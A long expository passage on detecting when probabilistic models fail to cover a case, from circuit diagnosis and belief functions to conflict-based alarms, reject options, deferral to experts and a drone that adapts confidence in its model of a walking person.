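Engineers who wrote programs for finding faults in circuits faced the same choice. Early programs had a list of the ways each component could fail, and they gave wrong diagnoses when a component failed in some other way. Most later programs had only a description of how each component should behave, and they treated a component as faulty if its correct behaviour contradicted the measurements. These programs could handle unforeseen faults, but they gave absurd faults as much weight as common ones. De Kleer and Williams point out in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989) that such a program would treat a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit after someone disconnects it.

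Their own program, Sherlock, combines the two approaches. Each component has a working mode, a mode for each known kind of failure, and an *unknown* mode. The unknown mode has no description of the component's behaviour, so no measurement can contradict it.

Their example is a row of three inverters, A, B and C, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When the input is 0, the final output should be 1, but it is 0. Each inverter has a 99% chance of working. A and B usually fail by sticking at 1 and C by sticking at 0, each with a probability of 0.8%. The opposite fault and the unknown mode each have a probability of 0.1%. When a diagnosis doesn't predict a measurement, Sherlock treats every possible value as equally likely, so an unknown fault gives each output a probability of one half.

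| Diagnosis | Input 0 gives output 0 | Input 1 also gives output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C stuck at 0 | 43% | 45% |
| B stuck at 1 | 43% | 45% |
| A stuck at 0 | 5% | 6% |
| One inverter failing in an unknown way | 2.7% for each inverter | 1.4% for each inverter |

All three faults in the table would certainly produce the second output, while an unknown fault had only an even chance of producing it, so the probability of each unknown fault roughly halves. It would halve again after each further measurement that matched what the listed faults would produce.

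Suppose the second output had been 1. An inverter stuck at one value makes the final output the same for every input, so no combination of stuck inverters could give 0 and then 1. Only diagnoses with at least one inverter in the unknown mode would remain, and each inverter would have about a one-in-three chance of being the faulty one. A program limited to the listed faults would have no diagnosis left. De Kleer and Williams report that early programs in this position took useless measurements or gave up.

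This protection weakens Sherlock's conclusions. An unknown fault is compatible with any observation, so the program can clear a component only gradually, by finding that another explanation predicts the observations better. Knowledge of how parts fail also helps in choosing the next measurement. When B and C are the main suspects, the best place to measure is between them. On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is useless, de Kleer and Williams calculate a score of 0.31 for that point and 0.72 for the point between A and B. If all faults were equally likely, the two points would be equally informative.

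Assuming that every value is equally likely under "other" is also a guess, and de Kleer and Williams acknowledge that it is sometimes wrong. The assumption matters little for a wire that carries 0 or 1. But for a gauge with a hundred possible readings, a single reading that matches what a listed fault would produce would cut the odds of an unknown fault by a factor of a hundred.

Adding modes also increases the number of candidate diagnoses, from $2^n$ when each of $n$ components is simply good or bad to $k^n$ when each has $k$ modes. Twenty components with four modes each have about a trillion. Sherlock therefore considers only the most probable diagnoses, usually about five, and ignores any that are less than a hundredth as probable as the best one. This made the method practical for circuits of up to 400 gates. In the example, the three unknown faults were probable enough to be considered.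 If their prior probability had been a twentieth as high, Sherlock would have ignored them until later evidence ruled out the leading candidates.

An unknown mode also covers only the part of the model to which the designer attaches it. Kuhn and de Kleer's *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* describes *interaction faults*, in which every component meets its specification but several together cause a failure. Giving each component an unknown mode misses these faults, because no single component is broken. Listing every possible interaction would again require someone to know all the faults in advance.

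### Belief left over for the empty set

Ordinary probability theory divides all belief among the listed possibilities. The theory of *belief functions*, which the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976, can also assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The amounts of belief, called masses, add up to one. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen, 2013), a paper from 1986, gives the example of a texture in aerial photographs that indicated a building in 70% of the training images. If there is a 30% chance that those images are irrelevant to a new region, "building" gets a mass of 49%, "not a building" gets 21%, and the remaining 30% goes to the two together, meaning "don't know".

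*Dempster's rule* combines two independent pieces of evidence. It multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other, and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product goes to the empty set, written $\emptyset$:

$$m(\emptyset) = \sum_{X \cap Y = \emptyset} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y).$$

The usual form of the rule then discards this mass and divides the remaining masses by $1 - m(\emptyset)$ so that they sum to one again.

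The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1984 how badly this can fail. In Cohen's version, two analysts try to identify an object at a particular location. One works from photographs and assigns 99% to a field and 1% to a forest. The other works from independent human intelligence and assigns 99% to a building and 1% to a forest. They overlap only on forest, and the product of those two values is 0.0001. The other 99.99% of the mass goes to the empty set, so after the division the program assigns 100% to forest, which both analysts thought very unlikely.

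Shafer replied that this is correct if both analysts are perfectly reliable, since each has ruled out the other's favourite. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the figures are likelihoods. If the analysts are fallible, the program should discount their reports before combining them. Cohen tried this and found the result uncomfortably sensitive to the size of the discounts. Moving 1% of one analyst's mass and 2% of the other's to "don't know" changes the answer from 100% forest to 66% field, 32% building and 1% forest. The field is twice as credible as the building only because the two guessed discounts differ by one point. With discounts of 29% and 30%, the two come out nearly equal. Cohen's deeper objection was that Shafer's theory requires a judgement of reliability that ignores what the analysts reported, although their disagreement is the best evidence that one of them is unreliable.

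Philippe Smets proposed leaving the mass on the empty set where it is. In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, a 1992 paper, Smets (2013) interprets this mass as the amount of contradiction in a person's evidence, which the division would hide. He also considers people who can list only the possibilities they can think of, and who implicitly assume that the truth is on their list. Mass on the empty set can then represent the belief that would have gone to the possibilities they failed to imagine. *About Updating* (2013) calls the version without the division the open-world rule. That rule still gives an answer when the evidence contradicts everything on the list, whereas the closed-world rule would divide by zero.

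This idea is attractive because the program gets a figure for "none of the above" without anyone inventing a likelihood for it. But the figure is the same whatever caused the contradiction. The analysts' 99.99% might arise because the object is a lake, or because one of them had information about the wrong location. Smets saw no sharp limit above which the mass becomes unacceptable, and thought that deciding how to reduce it requires information from outside the model.

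*Representing and eliciting knowledge about uncertain evidence and its implications* (Laskey, Cohen and Martin, 1989) describes a system in which an expert states the premises behind each argument and how strongly to believe them, and conflict prompts a revision of the assumptions. It suggests using the mass on the empty set, $m(\emptyset)$, as the warning measure. A year later, Laskey pointed out that if all the mass is on single possibilities, as in a Bayesian model, $1 - m(\emptyset)$ is simply the raw probability of the data, which has no natural threshold. The 1989 proposal did not specify how high the conflict had to be to prompt a revision.

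Complete agreement can even look like nearly total conflict. Suppose ten analysts all report 60% for field and 40% for forest. Dempster's rule treats each report as independent evidence that means "field" with probability 60% and "forest" with probability 40%, so all ten mean the same thing only 0.6% of the time. The other 99.4% goes to the empty set. If the analysts had put their 40% on "don't know", nothing would have gone to the empty set.

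### The catch-all in the philosophy of science

Scientists can't list every theory that might explain their data. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson name the philosopher Abner Shimony (1970) as an early advocate of adding a catch-all to cover the rest. Savage made a similar argument in an exchange with the statistician George Barnard, reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015). He said that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else", whose probability is usually very small though poorly defined. He admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" is especially vague, and called this "an unpleasant reality".

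We can still compare two listed hypotheses when the catch-all's likelihood is vague, because that likelihood affects only the total by which Bayes' rule divides, and the total cancels. For the earlier patient with an unlisted disease, C remains 6.7 times as probable as B whatever likelihood we give the catch-all. This ratio is enough for a doctor who must choose between treating B and treating C, but not for deciding whether to order more tests.

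In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) accept the vagueness and describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of one. For the patient with ten abnormal tests, a set that allowed any chance from 30% to 70% per test would put the probability of an unlisted disease anywhere between 0.6% and 97%, given a 1% prior. This represents the uncertainty more honestly than picking a column, but gives the doctor very little guidance.

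When somebody proposes a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "some disease other than those listed" has to exclude a new disease too once researchers discover it.

A Bayesian's predictions normally come to agree with the true hypothesis in the long run if that hypothesis is on the list from the start. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses this guarantee because it accepts new theories at any time. False theories can keep arriving, each made to fit the data already collected, like the "20-20 hindsight" straw model. The proposed remedy is to credit a new theory with the probabilities that the agent gave to the past data. The theory then gains nothing from fitting old results and can become more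 credible only by predicting new ones.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Suppose the program's builders learn of a fourth disease and add it to the list. Bayes' rule does not determine the new probabilities, because it covers only learning that a listed possibility is true or false. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in 2013, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible possibilities that were already on the list, and $P^+$ is the distribution after the list grows, then

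$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If the three diseases had priors of 50%, 30% and 20%, giving the fourth 10% reduces them to 45%, 27% and 18%. The rule does not determine the 10%.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is often reasonable but not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both.

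The same effect can occur in medicine. Suppose the fourth disease looks just like A, and ten of every fifty patients recorded as having A really had the new disease. The sensible new figures are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the ratio of A to B falls from 5:3 to 4:3. Keeping the old ratio would mean relying on records that the discovery had shown to be wrong.

The rule can also fail when an old possibility merely splits into finer ones. You expect a film to be either a thriller or a comedy, with equal probability. Then you realise that its language could be easy or difficult, and that this cinema's owner probably prefers easy films. If easy language has a probability of 80%, and 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 62%. (The numbers are invented, but the example is Steele and Stefánsson's.)

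A defender could split the change into two steps, first adding the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then revising the ratios in light of it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the steps to explain the revision. They think a new possibility can change how all the old ones relate to one another, so there is no clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and those that should stay fixed. For a program, this means that adding a disease may require someone to re-examine the whole table, even if rescaling the old numbers is a reasonable first step.

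Steele and Stefánsson are also sceptical of catch-alls. "Something else" means everything outside the listed possibilities, and they doubt that a person can grasp the complete set of possibilities needed to define it. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* rejects the case against catch-alls and treats awareness growth as getting better at telling possibilities apart. On this view, someone who learns of a new disease divides a possibility that was already there. Steele and Stefánsson concede that people have beliefs about many things they cannot describe precisely, and they object mainly to making catch-alls compulsory. The objection seems even weaker for a diagnostic program, since "a disease not on this list" is clear even though the builders have no description of its symptoms.

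People can still learn how often to expect such surprises. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, start from the puzzle that each new possibility surprises us, yet we learn to recognise when we are likely to have missed something. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of a catch-all on a person's past experience of such omissions. A hospital could do the same by counting how many patients turned out to have a disease missing from its program's list. If one in 200 did, 0.5% would be a reasonable prior for "other". The hospital would still not know how probable ten abnormal tests are under a disease that nobody has described, so it could get any answer from 0.3% to 93%.

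## What to do after an alarm

A rare case can set off an alarm even when the model is adequate, so the system or its user should look for a rare explanation within the model before concluding that the model is inadequate.

### Explaining a conflict away

Mr Holmes's burglar alarm was ringing, but the seismometer in his house showed no vibration. These findings had a conflict of 4.5 bits. Jensen and colleagues added a flood to his network as another possible cause of the alarm, with a prior probability of one in a thousand. The conflict was still 4.5 bits, although the network now contained a good explanation for both findings. The prior probability of a flood is so low that adding it hardly changes the joint probability of the findings.

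Their test treats the proposed explanation $H$ as one more finding and asks whether the conflict disappears. The joint probability of the findings and $H$ is $P^a(x,\ldots,y)\,P^a(H \mid x,\ldots,y)$, so

$$\mathrm{conf}(x,\ldots,y,H) = \log_2\frac{P^a(x)\cdots P^a(y)\,P^a(H)}{P^a(x,\ldots,y)\,P^a(H \mid x,\ldots,y)} = \mathrm{conf}(x,\ldots,y) - \log_2\frac{P^a(H \mid x,\ldots,y)}{P^a(H)}.$$

The result is negative, and $H$ explains the conflict away, if

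$$\log_2\frac{P^a(H \mid x,\ldots,y)}{P^a(H)} > \mathrm{conf}(x,\ldots,y).$$

The findings must raise the log probability of $H$ by more than the conflict. For the flood, the increase is 5.6 bits, which exceeds the conflict of 4.5 bits. A program can calculate this increase for every state of every variable, so nobody has to think of the flood first.

An increase of 5.6 bits raises the probability of a flood about 49-fold, but only to about 5%. The flood is therefore a candidate explanation but still an improbable one. Holmes then looks out of the window and sees pouring rain, which raises the probability of a flood to 84%.

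By Bayes' rule, the test is equivalent to $P^a(x,\ldots,y \mid H) > P^a(x)\cdots P^a(y)$. This is a weak requirement, since $H$ only has to make the findings more probable than if they were unrelated. But a common condition cannot explain a large conflict, because the findings can raise its probability by a factor of at most $1/P^a(H)$. An earthquake, with a prior of 10%, can explain at most 3.3 bits of conflict. The wrong amplitude in MUNIN caused a conflict of 23.3 bits, so any state that explained it away would need a prior below one in ten million. Hardly any modeller would list a state that rare, so it is natural to suspect bad data or a case the model does not cover.

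### Why further evidence separates the two kinds of case

Holmes settled the matter with evidence unrelated to his alarm or his seismometer. More generally, Laskey recommends looking for evidence that would probably be present if the rare hypothesis were true and absent otherwise.

Suppose a patient's findings have a conflict of 6 bits and raise the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 30%. The doctor orders a new test that is positive in 90% of patients with the disease and 1% of other patients.

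| | Probability of the rare disease | Conflict | Conflict the disease can account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 6.0 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Positive result | 97% | 1.3 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Negative result | 4% | 6.5 bits | 5.4 bits |

A positive result removes most of the conflict. After a negative result, the rare disease no longer passes Jensen's test, so the model no longer has an explanation for the conflict. A case the model doesn't cover would usually give a negative result, because an unlisted disease or a swapped sample is not especially likely to produce the other signs of this rare disease.

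The new evidence must be free of the fault that caused the alarm. If the laboratory swapped two blood samples, a second test on the same tube may repeat the misleading result, so the doctor needs to draw new blood. The method will also miss an unlisted disease that resembles the rare one closely enough to give a positive test.

Laskey thinks that cases the model covers also deserve extra attention if the model gave them a very low probability. The builders may have modelled them less carefully. A program that builds its own networks may also have left out variables that seemed irrelevant while the rare hypothesis was improbable. So even though the patient has a 97% probability of having the rare disease, the system may still need a better model of that disease.

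### Removing the findings that do not fit

If no rare hypothesis explains the conflict, the next step is to find where it comes from. Nielsen and Jensen (2006), in *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants*, remove findings one at a time. Let $e_x$ be one finding and $e_{-x}$ all the others. The conflict then divides exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{conf}(e) = \log_2\frac{P^a(e_x)}{P^a(e_x \mid e_{-x})} + \mathrm{conf}(e_{-x}).$$

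The first part is large when the other findings make $e_x$ much less probable than it is by itself. The program removes the finding for which this part is largest, recalculates, and repeats until the conflict falls below a chosen threshold. Computer scientists call this procedure *greedy* because it takes the best single step each time without considering later steps.

In the machine with three sensors, each correct 95% of the time, readings of 1, 1 and 0 have a total conflict of 2.4 bits. Removing the third reading lowers the conflict by 3.3 bits, to −0.86, while removing either of the others leaves it unchanged, so the program removes the third. However, if a short circuit had forced the first two sensors to read 1, the program would have removed the only reading that the fault had not affected.

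### A trial in a power plant

Nielsen and Jensen developed this method while working with a Danish energy consortium on a coal-fired power station. They had hoped to build a network of the plant's possible faults, but the engineers could not specify the faults or how each would affect the readings. Faults were also too rare for a program to learn them from records, so the researchers modelled only normal operation and used the conflict measure to detect departures from it.

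Their data consisted of 9,600 cases recorded while the plant ran at 90% to 100% of capacity, each with 87 simultaneous readings. They sorted the values of each reading into three ranges and had a program learn a Bayesian network for one of the plant's four coal mills. Every variable in the network had a reading, so the check was fast enough to run every second.

They tested the model on recordings of 1,441 cases each, and analysed the two recordings of real faults before discussing them with the engineers. In one, the pipe carrying coal into the plant had clogged. The conflict became positive at observation 1136 and stayed positive, and the engineers later said the pipe had clogged sometime between observations 1100 and 1144. In the other, from a plant with a faulty temperature sensor, the conflict suggested that the fault had begun before the first observation, which the engineers also confirmed.

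Locating the faults was harder. For the clogged pipe, the greedy procedure singled out the sensor for the coal's water content. Removing that reading alone resolved the conflict, but the water content was not the problem. The model had no variable for a clogged pipe. It did include an energy balance relating the plant's load, the coal's water content and the air that dried the coal, and the blockage had disturbed that balance. Among the available variables, unusual water content best explained the disturbance. The engineers' analysis supported this interpretation, but a maintenance crew that took the result literally would have inspected the wrong thing.

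For the faulty sensor, the procedure picked six readings, and the engineers considered four of them relevant. The other two were set-points, the target values that operators choose. Nielsen and Jensen defended the selection of these set-points because the sensors disagreed with them.

Harmless changes also disturbed the conflict measure. It fluctuated between about observations 700 and 780 of the first recording, when the load briefly dropped from 99% to 84%. The model had learned from a plant running near full load, so a lower load was outside its small world. In a third recording, made when the coal was unusually wet and production was hard to regulate, the conflict averaged −7.4 bits, compared with −20 during normal operation in the first recording. Only a few values were above zero, so an operator who looked only for positive values would have missed the difference.

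This weakness was more serious in a second trial, on simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors. The conflict generally stayed negative even during large faults, because agreement among most sensors outweighed the disagreement of a few. Nielsen and Jensen therefore looked for sudden changes in the conflict by comparing its recent values with slightly older ones. Large leaks and breakdowns produced clear jumps, but small ones were much less visible, and the results depended heavily on how many past values the program compared.

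The agreement about the clogged pipe is persuasive because the researchers did their analysis without knowing when the fault had occurred. But two faults at one plant are not enough to establish a detection rate, and the trial did not measure how often the system would raise false alarms over months of ordinary operation.

### How many alarms are real

When uncovered cases are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose one case in 1,000 is uncovered and the alarm detects 90% of these. Under Laskey's limit, at most one covered case in 32 raises a false alarm at a threshold of 5 bits, and at most one in 1,024 at 10 bits. If the actual rates equal these limits, 100,000 cases produce the following alarms.

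| Threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 90 | 3,122 | 2.8% |
| 10 bits | 90 | 98 | 48% |

The second row is optimistic, because a higher threshold normally misses more uncovered cases. If detection fell to 50%, 50 alarms would be real, or 34% of the total. The lower threshold would then catch 40 more uncovered cases but raise about 3,060 more alarms. This is worthwhile if missing an uncovered case is more than about 77 times as bad as having to investigate an alarm.

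A designer who knows the costs can derive the threshold from them. Let $c$ be the cost of investigating a case and $L$ the larger loss from treating an uncovered case as if the model applied. Assume that an investigation always prevents the loss. It is worthwhile if $\varepsilon^* L > c$, where $\varepsilon^*$ is the probability that the case is uncovered, given the evidence. In terms of odds, this condition is

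$$\frac{\varepsilon^*}{1-\varepsilon^*} > \frac{c}{L-c}.$$

If the straw model accurately describes what happens when the background assumptions fail, a score of $s$ bits multiplies the prior odds by $2^s$. The alarm should therefore go off when

$$s > \log_2\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{c}{L-c}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the threshold is 10 bits if the loss is twice the cost of investigating, 6.8 bits if it is ten times the cost, and 3.3 bits if it is a hundred times. In practice, a straw model is only a rough guess about failures, so the designer has to treat these figures as a starting point and adjust the threshold after counting real and false alarms.

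### Ignoring, testing or referring

The right response also depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose mistreating an uncovered patient costs 100 units, referring a patient to a specialist costs 10, and a further test costs 1. The test gives a warning for 90% of uncovered patients and 5% of covered ones, and the hospital refers everyone with a warning. If the specialist is always right, the average costs per patient are as follows.

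| Probability that the case is uncovered | Ignore the alarm | Test first | Refer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.5** | 1.6 | 10 |
| 2.8% | 2.8 | **2.0** | 10 |
| 48% | 48 | 10.4 | **10** |

At the 5-bit threshold, where 2.8% of alarms are real, the hospital should collect more data. At 10 bits, with 90% detection, referring the patient immediately is slightly better. A program that gave the same response to every alarm would either waste specialists' time or harm patients.

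Revising the model is seldom worth the effort for a single patient. It makes more sense when the same failure is likely to recur, because the revision will also improve decisions for later patients.

### Chow's reject rule

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the theory of declining to answer to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow then analysed how declining more often reduces errors.

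The rule follows from comparing two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost $c$. If the most probable answer has a probability of $p$, giving it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The program should therefore refuse if

$$1-p > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1-c.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and $c = 0.2$. The program answers if either one has a probability above 80% and refuses otherwise. It does not need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, since it answers in both cases.

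The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, and an alarm is a reason to doubt that they are. The invented program that knew only three diseases gave disease C a probability of 78.4% both for a typical patient with C and for a patient with an unlisted disease. It would therefore treat the two patients the same way whatever the value of $c$. With $c = 0.2$ it would refuse to diagnose either patient, and with $c = 0.25$ it would diagnose both.

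*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*. A program rejects a case as ambiguous when it can't easily tell which of the known answers is right, and as novel when the case is unlike the data it learned from. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, while a conflict or surprise measure is meant to detect novelty, and a program needs both.

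The two can work together if the program has an estimate of $\varepsilon^*$. In the earlier calculation, allowing for a fourth disease lowered the probability of C to about 40% for the patient with the unlisted disease but left it near 78% for the typical patient. Using Chow's rule with $c = 0.25$, the program now diagnoses the typical patient and declines to diagnose the other.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single cut-off no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can compensate for a program that is regularly overconfident about disease C. They offer little protection against an unlisted disease, because it has no class and therefore no threshold.

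### Handing the case to a person

A refusal helps only if someone else can do better. In research on *learning to defer*, a program learns both to classify cases and to decide which ones to pass to a human expert. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the ideal rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. If a doctor would be right 70% of the time, the program should diagnose a patient itself when its top diagnosis has a 78% probability, and pass the patient to the doctor when that probability is 40%.

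An expert's accuracy changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their program uses whether the expert was right about recent cases. In tests on general images, chest X-rays and hate speech, the combined system was more accurate with this program than with one that assumed constant reliability. The experts in these tests were simulated, although some were modelled on the declining accuracy of real people who had labelled images.

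In use, such a program can check the expert only on cases it has handed over, so it may be slow to detect that a tired radiologist has recovered. The rule also relies on the model's own estimate of its probability of being right, so an overconfident model will keep cases its knowledge doesn't cover when it should hand them over, however well it tracks the expert's accuracy.

People may also behave differently when they know that a program has declined to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each handled three cases alone and then six with a program. The program showed half the clinicians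 every prediction, while for the other half it withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the conditions that the program tended to get wrong. This fell to 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than when working alone. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps some took a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not.

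The experimenters used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of those withheld were correct. A real alarm would make many more mistakes. The study is therefore strong evidence that a hospital should not estimate the benefit of referral from how well its doctors perform without a program. If the specialist can also be wrong, the cost of referral in the table above would rise, and testing first might become the better choice.

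### Searching for the exception

The person or program revising the model needs to decide what to examine first. Laskey suggests suspecting an argument if changing its strength would greatly reduce the conflict, if one of its rebuttals has become probable, or if something the system now knows undermines the reasons behind it. The system could start with the possible exceptions that were most probable beforehand, that would change the answer most, or that take the least effort to check.

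These priorities can favour different orders of checking, and Laskey gave no formula for combining them. When only one exception can be true, a sensible compromise is to rank each by its probability divided by the time needed to check it. Suppose a conflict has a 20% chance of being due to a typing error, which takes 2 minutes to check, a 30% chance of being due to a swapped sample, which takes 10 minutes, and a 50% chance of being due to an unlisted disease, which takes two days to investigate. A clerk should check for the typing error and the swapped sample first, even though the disease is the most probable explanation, because those 12 minutes have an even chance of saving two days. If the patient could die within hours, the doctors should start investigating the disease at once, because it would change the treatment most.

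### Building a new model from stored knowledge

If the knowledge base already contains the exception and only the current network lacks it, the system can build a new network. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes several programs that use this method, called *knowledge-based model construction*.

One of them, ALTERID, stores general rules with probabilities. In an aircraft example, a bearing fault in a DC-10 engine produces heavy smoke 75% of the time, while an engine without the fault does so 1% of the time. When a user asks about a proposition, ALTERID works backwards through its possible causes until it reaches known facts or prior probabilities. It then works forwards from each of these causes to find other facts that could bear on the question. This produces a Bayesian network for that particular aircraft.

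Adding a cause to a network raises a practical problem. The alarm in Mr Holmes's house originally had two causes, so its table had four rows, and adding a flood doubles the number to eight. An engineer may know how often floods set off alarms but have no figures for a flood during a burglary. FRAIL3, another of the programs, can fill such gaps with a *noisy-OR* rule, which assumes that each cause works independently. If one cause produces the effect with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, both together produce it with probability

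$$p + (1-p)\,q.$$

If a burglary alone sets off the alarm 99% of the time and a flood alone does so 90% of the time, the two together set it off 99.9% of the time, assuming that each fails to trigger it independently of the other. Under this assumption, the engineer needs only one new number to add floods to the model, the 90%. The assumption would be wrong if, say, the flood cut off the alarm's electricity before the burglary.

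A program must also stop adding variables at some point. Wellman and colleagues note that in medicine almost any event can be linked to any other by some chain of associations. A larger model takes longer to build and run, and each addition brings more uncertain numbers. Their program SUDO-PLANNER therefore starts with a coarse model and adds detail in steps. In one example, it starts with a direct link between a larger aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, and a worse outcome for the patient. It then replaces this link with a path through the risk of rupture, and later adds the operation that would repair the artery. In *Integrating Model Construction and Evaluation*, Goldman and Breese (1992) likewise alternate between building a network and evaluating it, so that the program can weigh the quality of its answer against the computation needed for further construction.

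New information can make a finished network obsolete. Wellman and colleagues found that most such systems could not tell whether an earlier recommendation still held after a small change in the facts. They proposed attaching to each model a list of the assumptions it depended on, and mentioned Laskey's measures as a possible trigger for revision. None of the programs was ready for routine use in 1992, and none explicitly calculated costs and benefits to control how it built a network. They also could not have added the clogged pipe to the power plant's model unless someone had already described clogged pipes in the knowledge base.

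### Fitting the revision to one case

A revision made in response to an alarm can suffer from the same "20-20 hindsight" as a straw model chosen after the fact. After a conflict involving twenty findings, an engineer could add a "disease" that always produces exactly those twenty, but this addition wouldn't help with any other patient.

Searching through many candidate revisions creates the same danger, even if none of them was designed to fit the evidence. Suppose a program has a fixed list of 1,000 possible revisions, and its present model is correct. Each revision has at most a 1-in-1,024 chance of fitting the evidence 10 bits better than the present model, but the chance that at least one does can be as high as 98%. A 10-bit improvement by the best of the thousand is therefore no reason to adopt it.

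Laskey relies on prior probabilities as one safeguard. A hypothesis constructed to fit the anomalies starts with a low prior, and fitting them may not be enough to overcome it. If the thousand revisions share the prior probability equally, each has a prior about 10 bits lower than the whole group's, which cancels the advantage of choosing the best. The safeguard is weaker when a person proposes the hypothesis after seeing the evidence, because it is hard to judge how plausible it would have seemed before.

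The other safeguard is to judge the revision only on cases that arrive after it is proposed. Laskey's forgetful agent does this with trial runs of new cases. To balance the drawbacks of short and long trials, Laskey suggests starting with short ones and gradually lengthening them.

New cases can be slow to arrive. If an unlisted disease affects one patient in 5,000, a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year will wait six months, on average, for the next one. In the meantime, the hospital can use the proposed disease as another straw model and send any patient who fits it to a specialist before the program recommends a treatment.

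## Robots and planning agents that doubt their models

A robot can test its model many times a second by comparing each prediction with what its sensors record next, whereas a hospital may wait months for a patient whose case shows whether a revised diagnosis program works. But a robot has less freedom to stop when its model may be wrong. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can set it aside and order a test, while a drone flying towards a pedestrian has to do something before it can gather more evidence.

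### Confidence in a model of a person

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, worked on this problem with a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts the person's path by assuming that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. Let $x$ be the person's position, $u$ a possible step, and $Q(x,u)$ the value of that step. Here the value is minus the total distance the person would walk by taking the step and then heading straight for the goal. The model is

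$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

If $\beta$ is large, the person nearly always takes the best step, and if it is zero, every step is equally likely. Researchers usually call $\beta$ the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks irrational under a drone's model that leaves out the spill.

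The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. Older observations gradually lose weight, so its confidence can recover.

Suppose $\beta$ can only be 3 or 0.1, and the drone starts by treating the two values as equally likely. The goal is far ahead, and the person can step one metre forward, left, right or back. A sideways step adds about one metre to the journey and a backward step adds two. If $\beta$ is 3, the person has a 91% chance of stepping forward and a 4.5% chance of stepping left. If $\beta$ is 0.1, these chances are 28% and 25%. The person takes three steps forward and then three to the left.

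| Steps seen so far | Probability that $\beta$ is 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is forward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 59% |
| Three forward | 97% | 89% |
| Three forward, one left | 87% | 82% |
| Three forward, two left | 54% | 62% |
| Three forward, three left | 18% | 39% |

The lower value works as a straw model because it describes an almost random walk, which fits the left turn better than the drone's usual description does. The drone's prediction spreads out as the evidence shifts, so it needs no alarm threshold. Its planner rejects any route point with an estimated collision probability above 1%, so a wider prediction generally makes the drone keep further away.

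Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and played them back to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a drone that adapted $\beta$ with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When the drone knew the person's goal and nothing was in the way, all three performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone generally stayed further from them than either of the others and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner.

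Surprisingly, keeping confidence permanently low was less safe than adapting it. One possible reason is that a drone with a very low $\beta$ models the person as walking almost at random, so it may predict too little movement in the direction they are actually going. After nine one-metre steps in random directions, a person would typically be about three metres from the start, while someone walking straight to a destination would be nine metres away.

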